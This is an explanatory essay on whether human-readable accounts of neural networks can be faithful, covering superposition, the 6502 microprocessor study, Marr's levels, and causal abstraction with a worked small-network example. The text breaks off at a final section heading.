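# Can a human-readable account of a neural network's computation be faithful?

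## What a faithful account of a network would have to be

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its designers choose the form of the arithmetic and the training procedure, and training then sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. A large language model has billions of them. No programmer wrote a rule for how the trained network should handle a given sentence, so reading its code will not reveal why it gave one answer and not another. Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain why. The explanation may be a paragraph of prose, a diagram of the parts that matter, or a short algorithm that the network supposedly carries out. Any such description that a person can read is an account of the network.

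Neural networks are enormous, so an account short enough for a person to follow must leave things out. Some critics conclude that it must also get things wrong. Whether that follows depends on what we require of an account and on how networks store information.

### Layers, activations and superposition

A network works in stages called layers, each of which holds a list of numbers. The next layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list that a layer holds while the network processes a particular input is the activation at that layer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of a layer, meaning one position in the list.

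In large language models, neurons that stand for only one thing seem to be rare. A single neuron might respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a more convenient ideal, an image classifier in which one neuron fires for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog's snout. Some neurons in image networks come close to this. The arrangement behind polysemantic neurons has an older name, distributed representation, in which each item is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many items. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others.

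Superposition goes one step further: the layer stores more items than it has neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons has to record three properties of a text: that it is in French, that it concerns law, and that it contains a date. Each property can have its own direction, which is a pair of numbers, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle. French gets (1, 0), law gets (−0.5, 0.87) and date gets (−0.5, −0.87). When a text has several of the properties, the layer holds the sum of their directions.

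A later layer detects which properties are present by computing a score for each one, multiplying the activation by that property's direction, position by position, and adding the products. For a French text, the score for law is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The ReLU then sets negative scores to zero.

| Present in the text | Activation (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Scores for French, law, date | Scores after the ReLU |
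|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Law | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Date | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Any property that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out, leaving the layer with the same values it would have for a text with none of them. The scheme therefore works only if the properties seldom occur together, a condition researchers call sparsity. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own. For example, a value of −0.5 on the first neuron fits a legal text and a text with a date equally well.

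Elhage and colleagues write the same scheme as h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here x lists the properties, h is the activation, the columns of W are the directions, and b is a small correction, which is zero in the table above. They trained networks of this size on synthetic data, and the arrangement appeared without anyone building it in. The networks had two neurons and five properties of differing importance. When all five properties were common, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never gained anything by storing more properties than it had neurons.

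Real layers have thousands of neurons, and directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere very little with one another. *Math for AI safety* shows that for any fixed amount of tolerated overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This doesn't prove that large models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

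### Properties that the word "faithful" runs together

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an account represents the reasoning behind a network's output, from plausibility, which is how well it convinces people. Most later discussion relies on this distinction. An account can be plausible and not be faithful at all. For example, if developers train a text generator on explanations written by humans and use it to comment on another model's decisions, it learns to sound like a person explaining, but nothing ties its comments to those decisions.

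An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks the words in a text on which its decision supposedly depended. It marks random nouns and verbs when the decision is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking markings, and their own performance improves, although the markings never show what the decision depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from cases like this that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, report studies of models that predict reoffending, college admission and credit, in which a plausible but unfaithful explanation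 could hide the model's reliance on race or gender.

Completeness is a separate matter again. Suppose a dinner guest tells her host that she came by train. Her answer is true even though it leaves out the walk to the station, the change at York and the delay. It would be false if she had driven. If she took the train for two stops and then a taxi for forty miles, her answer is true of part of the journey, but it misleads her host, who assumes the train brought her most of the way. An omission is harmless unless the listener assumes that nothing important was left out.

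Accounts of networks often imply that they describe the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that finds that a certain block of a language model retrieves facts about Paris. This may be true, and interventions (changing an internal state and observing what happens to the output) may confirm it, even though other parts of the model contribute to the same answers. The finding is then faithful but incomplete, and it doesn't justify the conclusion that the block is the whole mechanism.

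The best-known argument that strict faithfulness is out of reach comes from Jacovi and Goldberg. They reason that an interpretation is an approximation and so loses information, and that by the pigeonhole principle it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. Their conclusion may well be right about the methods they were considering, but the step from lost information to deviation needs another premise. The pigeonhole principle shows only that if a network has more ways of reasoning than the account has descriptions, some description must cover two different ways of reasoning. That description can still be true of both, just as "she came by train" is true whether she took the 6.10 or the 6.40. An account deviates only where it gives more detail than it can get right, or where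 it is taken to be complete.

A faithful account of a network has to describe how it produces its outputs, as well as match the outputs themselves. Suppose one pupil works out 6 × 15 by adding fifteens and another remembers the answer. A description of the first pupil's method is false of the second, however many sums they both get right. Yet many tests of explanations look only at outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They stated this assumption without defending it. Under it, a method fails if it gives different explanations of two models with identical outputs. Without it, both explanations might be correct, because the two models might work differently inside.

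Examining a network's internals does not automatically make an account of it faithful. Lyu and colleagues distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses. A researcher may be able to extract information about a sentence's grammar from a translation model's activations, even if the model never uses that information when it translates. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

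Explanations also differ in scope. Lyu and colleagues call an explanation of a single case local and an explanation of the model's general reasoning global. The local explanation "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000; at £45,000 you would have been offered one" may be exactly right for that applicant, but it does not explain the decision on the next one, whom the same network may have refused over an old debt. A local explanation has far fewer chances to be wrong because it has to hold for only one input. Jacovi and Goldberg saw this as one way out of the standstill: even a method that fails in general may be trustworthy for a particular task, a neighbourhood of similar inputs, or one decision.

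### The argument from distribution

All of this assumes that a network's computation can be truly described in terms a person understands. Walid Saba denies this in an essay on explainable AI in Communications of the ACM, which starts from distributed representation and concludes that nobody will ever explain a neural network. He argues that explanation requires semantics, because the parts an explanation mentions have to mean something. Semantics in turn requires being able to take a compound apart again, as a reader who knows the grammar can recover a sentence's words and how they fit together. Here he relies on Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 criticism of neural networks as models of the mind. But a network combines its numbers by adding them, and the original numbers can't be recovered from their sum.

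He gives the example of a neuron with two inputs and an output of 0.87. Inputs of 1 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and 0.37 produce that output, as do inputs of 0.3 and 2 with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and infinitely many other combinations. He concludes that neither the neuron nor any collection of neurons has a meaning.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to someone who can see nothing but the 0.87. A researcher who has the network also has its weights, which are fixed after training, and can record both inputs as they arrive, so there is no need to work backward from the 0.87. The point about meaning still holds, because no single number in this full record of the computation stands for anything a person has a word for. The record is true and complete, but it is useless as an account because nobody can read it.

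Whether a single neuron has a meaning depends on where it is in the network. Elhage and colleagues show that in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, the individual positions are arbitrary. One could scramble every list with the same invertible linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have the same network with entirely different "neurons", so no single position has a meaning of its own. Elsewhere, a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron a real unit of the computation and makes features more likely to line up with single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons of this kind are as sparse a basis for description as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation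 as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Saba's premise is therefore too strong as a general statement, though it holds for a good part of the network.

### The reply that meaning lies in directions

Saba allows that a group of hidden units usually represents some salient feature together, such as a cat's whiskers, and the standard reply to his argument starts from this point. In the two-neuron example, neither neuron alone corresponds to "law", but the direction (−0.5, 0.87) corresponds to it exactly. By a feature, most researchers mean a direction that someone takes to stand for one property of the input or the task. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen".

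Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Each layer begins by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, and a weighted sum can measure how strongly those activations point in a given direction, so the next layer can read a feature stored as a direction in a single step. Directions also pass causal tests in some cases. Barez and colleagues cite a direction in language models that makes the model refuse more requests when researchers add it to the activations, and fewer when they remove it. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports features in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 that consist of small groups of neurons firing together, correspond to human concepts, and steer the models better than sparse autoencoder features.

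But this reply assumes that activations decompose, meaning that each feature signifies the same thing whatever the values of the other features, and that features are directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* states both assumptions explicitly, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that the toy models depend on the second. Barez and colleagues judge the second assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They argue against treating it as universal, citing features that lie across several interacting regions of the activation space and computations that depend on non-linear transformations. They add that even the refusal direction may not be the only way a model represents refusal.

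Saba's worry about taking sums apart applies here in a milder form. The activation (0.5, 0.87) in the table is French plus law, but the same two numbers could just as well represent a single fourth property. Researchers choose between these readings by collecting activations from many inputs and looking for a set of directions in which each activation needs only a few. This is reasonable if the network's features really are sparse, but that is an assumption about the network, and an account in terms of the resulting features depends on it.

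The last assumption is that the directions have names. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as properties that humans understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts, and mention the suggestion that some computations have no faithful description in natural language, but they reserve the word "feature" for what a human can interpret. An account limited to features with names omits whatever in the activation has none, while an account that also allows unnamed features can cover everything but will contain entries that nobody can understand.

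### Three answers

One position is that every readable account is false somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this of existing methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as inherently simplified and potentially imprecise. Some theorems about complexity support a version of the claim.

Others hold that an account can be exactly true at its own level of abstraction, meaning the level of detail at which it describes the system. For example, a description of what a spreadsheet calculates is true of the computer running it, even though it doesn't mention transistors. Causal abstraction tests whether an account of a network is true in this sense by intervening on a simple algorithm, making matching interventions on the network, and comparing the effects.

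On the remaining view, the question can't be answered until someone specifies the explanation's reader and purpose. Lyu and colleagues observe that an explanation's form and goal can differ entirely between a developer and an end user. Philosophical critics of interpretability, including Zachary Lipton and Maya Krishnan, doubt that "interpretability" refers to a single property.

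## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Methods for explaining neural networks are hard to judge because nobody has the correct explanation to compare their results with. But people designed the microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, and undergraduates learn how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore used one to test the standard methods of neuroscience. If the methods work, they should recover the chip's known design from recordings of it.

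Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several of these chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Researchers can use the resulting simulator to read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, a more complete recording than any neuroscientist has of a brain. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it for ten seconds each, with nobody playing, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal.

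### What the analyses found

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by seeing what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. Disabling any of the others, a little under half of the total, stopped none of them.

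The chip's design contains no transistor specifically for Donkey Kong. Those 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game fails when it needs a part that no longer works. Disabling a transistor is an intervention, so it shows whether a game depends on that transistor, but not what the transistor is for. Calling one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore misstate its function, even though the game does depend on it.

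Jonas and Kording next made tuning curves, which plot a cell's activity against some property of what the animal sees or does. They counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted this against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular levels of brightness. The paper shows five of them, and Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five is directly related to brightness. The patterns probably came from differences between stages of the game.

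Correlations between transistors were no more informative. Among 64 transistors, most pairs showed almost no tendency to switch on together, but a model that treats the transistors as independent fails badly at predicting how often many of them switch on at once. Neuroscientists see the same pattern in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. Since a chip with very simple interactions also produces this pattern, it reveals little about what either system computes.

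Two of the analyses got part of the chip's design right. One of them, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another. It correctly indicated that the chip's registers, which each store a single number, affect its accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But for the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers.

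The other was dimensionality reduction, which approximates the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they knew. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, the regular pulse that keeps its parts in step, and one followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. These findings are true, but a researcher without the 25 known signals would have had six unlabelled curves, and even with labels, nobody could work out from the curves how the chip adds two numbers.

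Jonas and Kording attribute much of the failure to their experiments. A game uses many parts of the chip at once, so the effects of disabling one part are hard to interpret. Disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. The methods were also limited. The dimensionality reduction could capture only linear relations, although transistors interact non-linearly, and none of the analyses searched for parts made up of smaller parts. Knowing what to look for would also have helped, since someone who knows that chips contain adders can search for one.

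### One chip, several true descriptions

The engineers' account describes the chip at several levels of abstraction. Suppose a game adds three points to a score of five. In binary, the chip adds 011 to 101 and gets 1000. The following statements about this addition are all true.

| Level | A true statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | When these two transistors are on, the output wire connects to ground and its voltage is low | What a low voltage stands for |
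| Gates | This NAND gate outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1 | The transistors that make up the gate |
| Adder | In the rightmost column, 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1 | Which gates produce the carry |
| Registers | The accumulator held 5 and now holds 8 | How the chip did the addition |
| Program | The player's score rose by three | Where the chip keeps the score |

The statement about the accumulator is exactly true, not a rough version of the statements about transistors, and anyone can read it. It is true partly because engineers made it so. When a gate's inputs change, its output takes a moment to settle, and until then the description of the gate is false. Engineers run the clock slowly enough for the voltages to settle before another part of the chip uses them. Nobody ensures that a higher-level description of a trained network holds in this way, so researchers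 have to test whether it does. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test this.

Neuroscientists have their own scheme of levels, which began with four in Marr and Poggio's 1976 paper *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. The standard version, from David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*, has three. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. For example, the 6502 adds two numbers because the game has to keep score. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the information and what steps it takes. The 6502 writes the numbers in binary and adds them column by column, carrying as it goes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, which in the 6502 are transistors that switch on and off.

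A claim at one of Marr's levels can be true while a claim at the next is false. If a chip looked up a stored answer, "the chip adds 5 and 3" would still be true, but "the chip adds column by column" would be false. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) distinguish Marr's levels from levels of organisation, where a whole is at a higher level than its parts. The table shows levels of organisation, from parts to wholes. Marr's levels are different questions about the same thing, and we can ask all of them about a single adder or the entire chip.

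According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), neuroscientists usually want a simplified explanation of how a system transforms information, roughly at Marr's algorithmic level. A faithful account of a network must provide at least such an explanation.

### Choosing between true descriptions

If the descriptions are all true, something other than truth must make one a better explanation than another. According to the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, we explain an outcome by citing factors that make a difference to it, meaning that intervening on them would change it. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because the target was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too.

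In the same way, the score is 8 because the accumulator held 5 and the program added 3. Had the accumulator held 6, the score would be 9. A list of every transistor's state would include many details that could have been different without changing the score. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses the virtue of leaving out such details under the name proportionality. He also discusses a second virtue, stability. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. The Donkey Kong transistor's special connection with one game is not very stable, because it depends on which instructions the three games use and might disappear if Jonas and Kording added a fourth. The adder's output, by contrast, depends on its inputs whatever program is running.

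Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't select the right level. The scarlet explanation fails only if the alternative to scarlet is "any other colour", which includes crimson, and the pigeon pecks at crimson too. If the alternative is cyan, the explanation passes, because the pigeon doesn't peck at cyan. Requiring an explanation to cover every way the outcome could come about would favour "the target was red, or somebody fed the pigeon, or tickled its chin, or stimulated its cerebellum", and no scientist explains anything like that. She also points out that an account that describes the inner mechanism always lets us answer more what-if questions than one that leaves it out. On the 6502, we can use the transistor simulator to answer every question that the register description can answer, and also to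 find out what would happen if a particular transistor stuck. If the best explanation is the one that lets us answer the most questions, the simulator will always be better than the register description, even though nobody can read it.

Her objection is strong against the idea that difference-making alone determines the right level. It is much weaker once someone has chosen the outcome to explain and the changes to consider. A programmer who wants to know why the score is 8 can ignore any detail that could vary without affecting the score, though a technician with a faulty chip would need some of those details.

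### Whether a trained network has a design to recover

When the methods failed on the 6502, they were clearly at fault, because a good account of the chip already existed. If similar methods fail on a trained network, the reason could also be that no such account exists. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the same doubt about brains, since nobody knows whether a brain has the chip's kind of hierarchy. Network researchers have an advantage over Jonas and Kording because they can choose inputs that isolate one task and set an activation to any value, instead of only disabling parts.

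In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that the computation a neural network learns has a short description. Students understand the code that defines a network that can learn to recognise objects, which takes fewer than 100 lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and in 2019 nobody could explain how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

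Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any handful of rules leaves out many others that matter. They think recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns tend to hold them, and a famous song has red ones. Better notation can't shorten such facts. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had mostly stalled at around 100,000 adjustable numbers, still far more than anyone can read.

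They therefore recommend describing the network's architecture (how its parts connect), its objective (the score training is meant to improve) and its learning rule (how the weights change in response to examples). This description fits on a few pages, but it explains how the network came about. An engineer can use it to predict what a different objective would do, but not to explain why the finished network mistook a particular cat for a dog. It also leaves out the training data, which by Lillicrap and Kording's own argument supply most of the information. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises this problem too, but suggests that shorter descriptions of the trained network itself may be possible, because only certain sets of weights perform well and they may share some essential property.

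The limits on compressing a network are a serious obstacle to a complete account, but an incomplete one could still be short and true. The engineers' account of the 6502 is short because it omits the programs the chip can run, and an account of how a network looks up facts about balloons could likewise omit the facts. Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out such an account. They say someone may still find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and they list strong modularity among the properties that might make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

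Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, go further and argue that a network need not learn a short rule even when one exists. They trained a network of 902 neurons and about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with inputs between −5 and 5. Its predictions matched the wave almost perfectly on new inputs from that range but were useless outside it, where anyone who knew the rule could have continued the wave. When they extended the data to the range from −15 to 15, with an arbitrary curve on either side of the original sine wave, and retrained the network, it fitted the new curve just as well.

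Hasson and colleagues call this direct fit. Given enough examples, a network can do well by interpolating between them, without any model of the rule that generated them. Someone who searched the first network for a sine function might well find something like one, but only because Hasson and colleagues had put a sine function into the data. They compare training to evolution, another blind process whose results people mistake for elegant design. They likewise warn that the structure inside a face-recognition network with 140 million weights generally reflects how faces vary in the world, and that researchers should be wary of treating it as the network's own.

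The sine experiment shows that "this network computes the sine of its input" is close to true for inputs between −5 and 5 but false as a general claim. This result is only about the network's outputs. The network might still produce them by steps that a person could follow, even if those steps fail beyond 5.

The best reply to both arguments is that training may produce modular structure. If many inputs require the same step, a network that learns the step once can reuse it for all of them. Hasson and colleagues concede that language models such as GPT-2 may pick up some syntax just from the text they train on. They would call this syntax a by-product of the data and the fitting. Even if it is, a faithful account can mention it if the network uses it to reach its outputs.

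*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that supports this reply. It was trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so the answer is yes for a pair of matching shapes and a pair of matching faces. Psychologists had suggested a simple method: decide whether each pair matches, then compare the two answers. Researchers looked for these intermediate answers in separate groups of neurons, much as one could point to the 6502's adder on the silicon, but found them only after a rotation, which means measuring the activations along new directions instead of neuron by neuron. The network had learned the steps, but they didn't each have their own neurons, so an experimenter who disabled neurons one at a time would probably have missed them.

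This is only one small network, and its task was one that psychologists had already divided into steps. The result would be more convincing if researchers found structure that nobody had proposed beforehand, and found it again after retraining the network from different random weights. The parts would also have to keep their functions on new kinds of input, which the Donkey Kong transistor probably would not. Searching untrained networks would be a useful control, because modules that also appear there cannot be attributed to training. It would be evidence for direct fit if the network followed the supposed rule only near its training examples, and if changing one of the supposed parts did not have the effect that the rule predicts.

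## A thirteen-variable network with an exact two-step description

In the trained network that compared pairs of objects, the steps of the method appeared only after a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a much smaller network for the same task, with hand-chosen weights, that needs no rotation. Its thirteen variables are four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Their two-step description of it is again the psychologists' method of checking whether each pair is equal, then whether the two answers agree. This description is exactly true for the inputs it was written for, and a reader can confirm that with pencil and paper.

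### The network and its description

The inputs x₁ and x₂ form the first pair, and x₃ and x₄ form the second. Each input is 0 or 1. Every later layer multiplies the list before it by a matrix of weights and applies the ReLU. These are the matrices, with the sign of the last two weights corrected:

```
W₁ =   1  −1   0   0      W₂ =   1  −1   1   0      W₃ =   1
      −1   1   0   0             1  −1   1   0             1
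       0   0   1  −1            −1   1   0   1            −0.99
       0   0  −1   1            −1   1   0   1            −0.99
```

The first two units of the first hidden layer, h₁ and h₂, hold ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At least one of them is always zero, and their sum is the absolute difference between x₁ and x₂. Call this gap a. The other two units, h₃ and h₄, do the same for the second pair, whose gap is b. The second hidden layer then holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

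y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means that the two answers agree, and anything above 0 means that they differ.

The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a sign error. With plus signs, the network would output 1.98 for two unequal pairs with gaps of 1, getting one of its basic cases wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the larger example that this one simplifies, and its output formula has minus signs in both places.

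To compare the description with the network, we write both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network already has this form. In the description, B₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 if not, B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. We then match each of these variables to parts of the network.

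| Variable in the description | Part of the network | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Four inputs | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | The same values |
| B₁ | h₁ and h₂ | 1 if the two units are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B₂ | h₃ and h₄ | 1 if the two units are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0, otherwise 0 |
| None | The second hidden layer | None |

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any simplification of this sort consists of three operations. Here we drop the second hidden layer, merge the units of the first layer into two pairs, and merge the many values each pair can take into "equal" and "unequal".

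### One intervention, carried out twice

Suppose the first pair of inputs is 1, 0 and the second is 1, 1. The first pair is unequal and the second is equal, so the answers differ. To make the network treat the second pair as unequal without changing the inputs, we set h₃ and h₄ to 1 and 0, the values they would have if the second pair were 1, 0. Replacing a value with the one that another input would have produced is called an interchange intervention. The matching intervention on the description sets B₂ to 0.

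| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0 |
| C, translated from y | 0 | 1 |
| B₁ and B₂ in the description | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| C, computed by the description | 0 | 1 |

The two values of C match before and after. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if they match for every permitted intervention. In other words, it must make no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the description. In symbols, with N for the network and M for the description:

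τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(M_ω(i)).

Here i is an intervention on the network, and Nᵢ is the network with i applied. Run gives the values of all the variables, τ translates the network's values into the description's, and ω translates the intervention.

We can test every intervention in this network by checking four cases, because a and b are each 0 or 1 whatever the inputs and whichever of these interventions we make. The output is 0 when a and b are equal and 0.01 when they differ. The description gives the right answer in all four cases. In the larger example the objects are three shapes, which makes 81 possible inputs and 531,441 interventions that set both intermediate answers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that confirms that the description matches the network there too.

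The description can fail outside the permitted interventions. Suppose we set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, which no input does, since at least one of the two is always zero. The translation would set B₁ to 1 because the units are equal, but the network would add them and get a gap of 2. With an equal second pair, the network's output would be 0.02, meaning "differ", while the description's output would be "agree". The definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard apply to this example rules such cases out by limiting interventions to values that some input produces. This is reasonable if the description is only meant to cover how the network handles its inputs, but it would not justify using the description to predict the effects of damage.

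### Where the description stops being true

The network's arithmetic works for any numbers, but the paper's claim covers only inputs of 0 and 1 because the description's inputs are binary. The paper does not calculate what happens with larger numbers. The results below follow from the formula for y.

| Gaps (a, b) | \|a − b\| − 0.99(a + b) | Output y | Network | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
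| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Agree | Agree |
| (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | Differ | Differ |
| (1, 1) | −1.98 | 0 | Agree | Agree |
| (1, 199) | 0 | 0 | Agree | Agree |
| (1, 200) | 0.01 | 0.01 | Differ | Agree |

The last row could come from the pairs 0, 1 and 0, 200. Both are unequal, so the answers agree, but the network's output marks them as different. This happens because the network compares the sizes of the gaps without first reducing each one to "equal" or "unequal". When b is the larger gap, the middle column equals 0.01b − 1.99a, which is above zero exactly when b is more than 199 times a. Changing the last two weights to −0.999 would raise this limit to 1,999 times. A weight of exactly −1 would remove the limit, but the output would then always be 0, even when the answers differ.

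A readable account can therefore be exact over a stated range of inputs and false outside it. An equally short account is true for all real-valued inputs: the network measures the gap in each pair and reports a difference if one gap is more than 199 times the other. Readability therefore doesn't explain why the two-step description fails at (1, 200). The alternative account even gives the right answer when we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, if we take their sum as the gap. Both accounts are true for inputs of 0 and 1, and someone who wants to know how the network solves the original task may still prefer the two-step description because it explains what the arithmetic achieves.

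Neither account includes the four units of the second hidden layer, but these units affect the network's answer. For example, if the first pair is unequal and the second is equal, setting the layer's first unit to 0 changes the output from 0.01 to 0, which changes the answer. No one could predict this from the two-step description, because none of its variables corresponds to that unit. The description is incomplete rather than false, because it doesn't cover how the network compares the two answers.

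### Finding the range in a trained network

In a larger trained network, nobody can tell from the weights where a description fails. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the description produce the same output. A middling score is hard to interpret because the description might be slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and useless for the rest.

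Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how to tell these apart. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers, to judge whether statements of the form "(P and Q) or R" are true, where P, Q and R each say whether two symbols match or differ. The model was right 99.7 per cent of the time. They then tested a deliberately crude description, in which a set of directions in the seventh layer holds the final answer, and it scored about 0.78.

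Li and colleagues next sorted the inputs into groups within which the interventions almost always worked. In one group, "P and Q" was nearly always false, so the whole statement nearly always had the same truth value as R. A part of the network that tracked only R could therefore be mistaken for one that tracked the final answer. In the other group, "P and Q" was true, and interventions that swapped values between the groups often failed. These failures showed that the description needed a variable for "P and Q". The researchers added one, found a near-perfect match for it elsewhere in the network, and repeated the procedure to find a variable for P. The model's training data contained only statements and their truth values, with no instruction to work in these steps.

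### One system, two sets of variables

When the variables in a description don't have their own units in the network, Geiger, Harding and Icard allow the system to be translated into new variables first, as long as no information is lost. The rotation was one such translation. They give another that is much more questionable.

Suppose a circuit has four binary inputs and no part that checks whether the second pair is equal. D₁ records whether the first pair is equal, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. The final answer is 1 when the pairs are both equal or both unequal. We can still define a variable B₂ that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ have the same value, and for every input, B₂ correctly records whether the second pair is equal. For example, with the pairs 1, 0 and 1, 1, only the second pair is equal, so D₁ and D₂ are both 0 and B₂ is 1. If we rename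 D₁ as B₁ and use B₂ in place of D₂, the circuit becomes exactly the two-step description, and we can still recover D₂ from B₁ and B₂.

We can intervene on the two-step description by changing one value, setting B₁ to 1. The same intervention on the circuit requires setting D₁ to 1 and also replacing the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. The circuit then behaves as the description predicts, but we have had to rewrite part of it.

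By the definition of causal abstraction, the circuit checks whether the second pair is equal if we allow this translation. Some restriction on translations seems necessary, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that without one, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. Many researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps. But Geiger, Harding and Icard note that some small networks store information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss.

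### Prediction as the test

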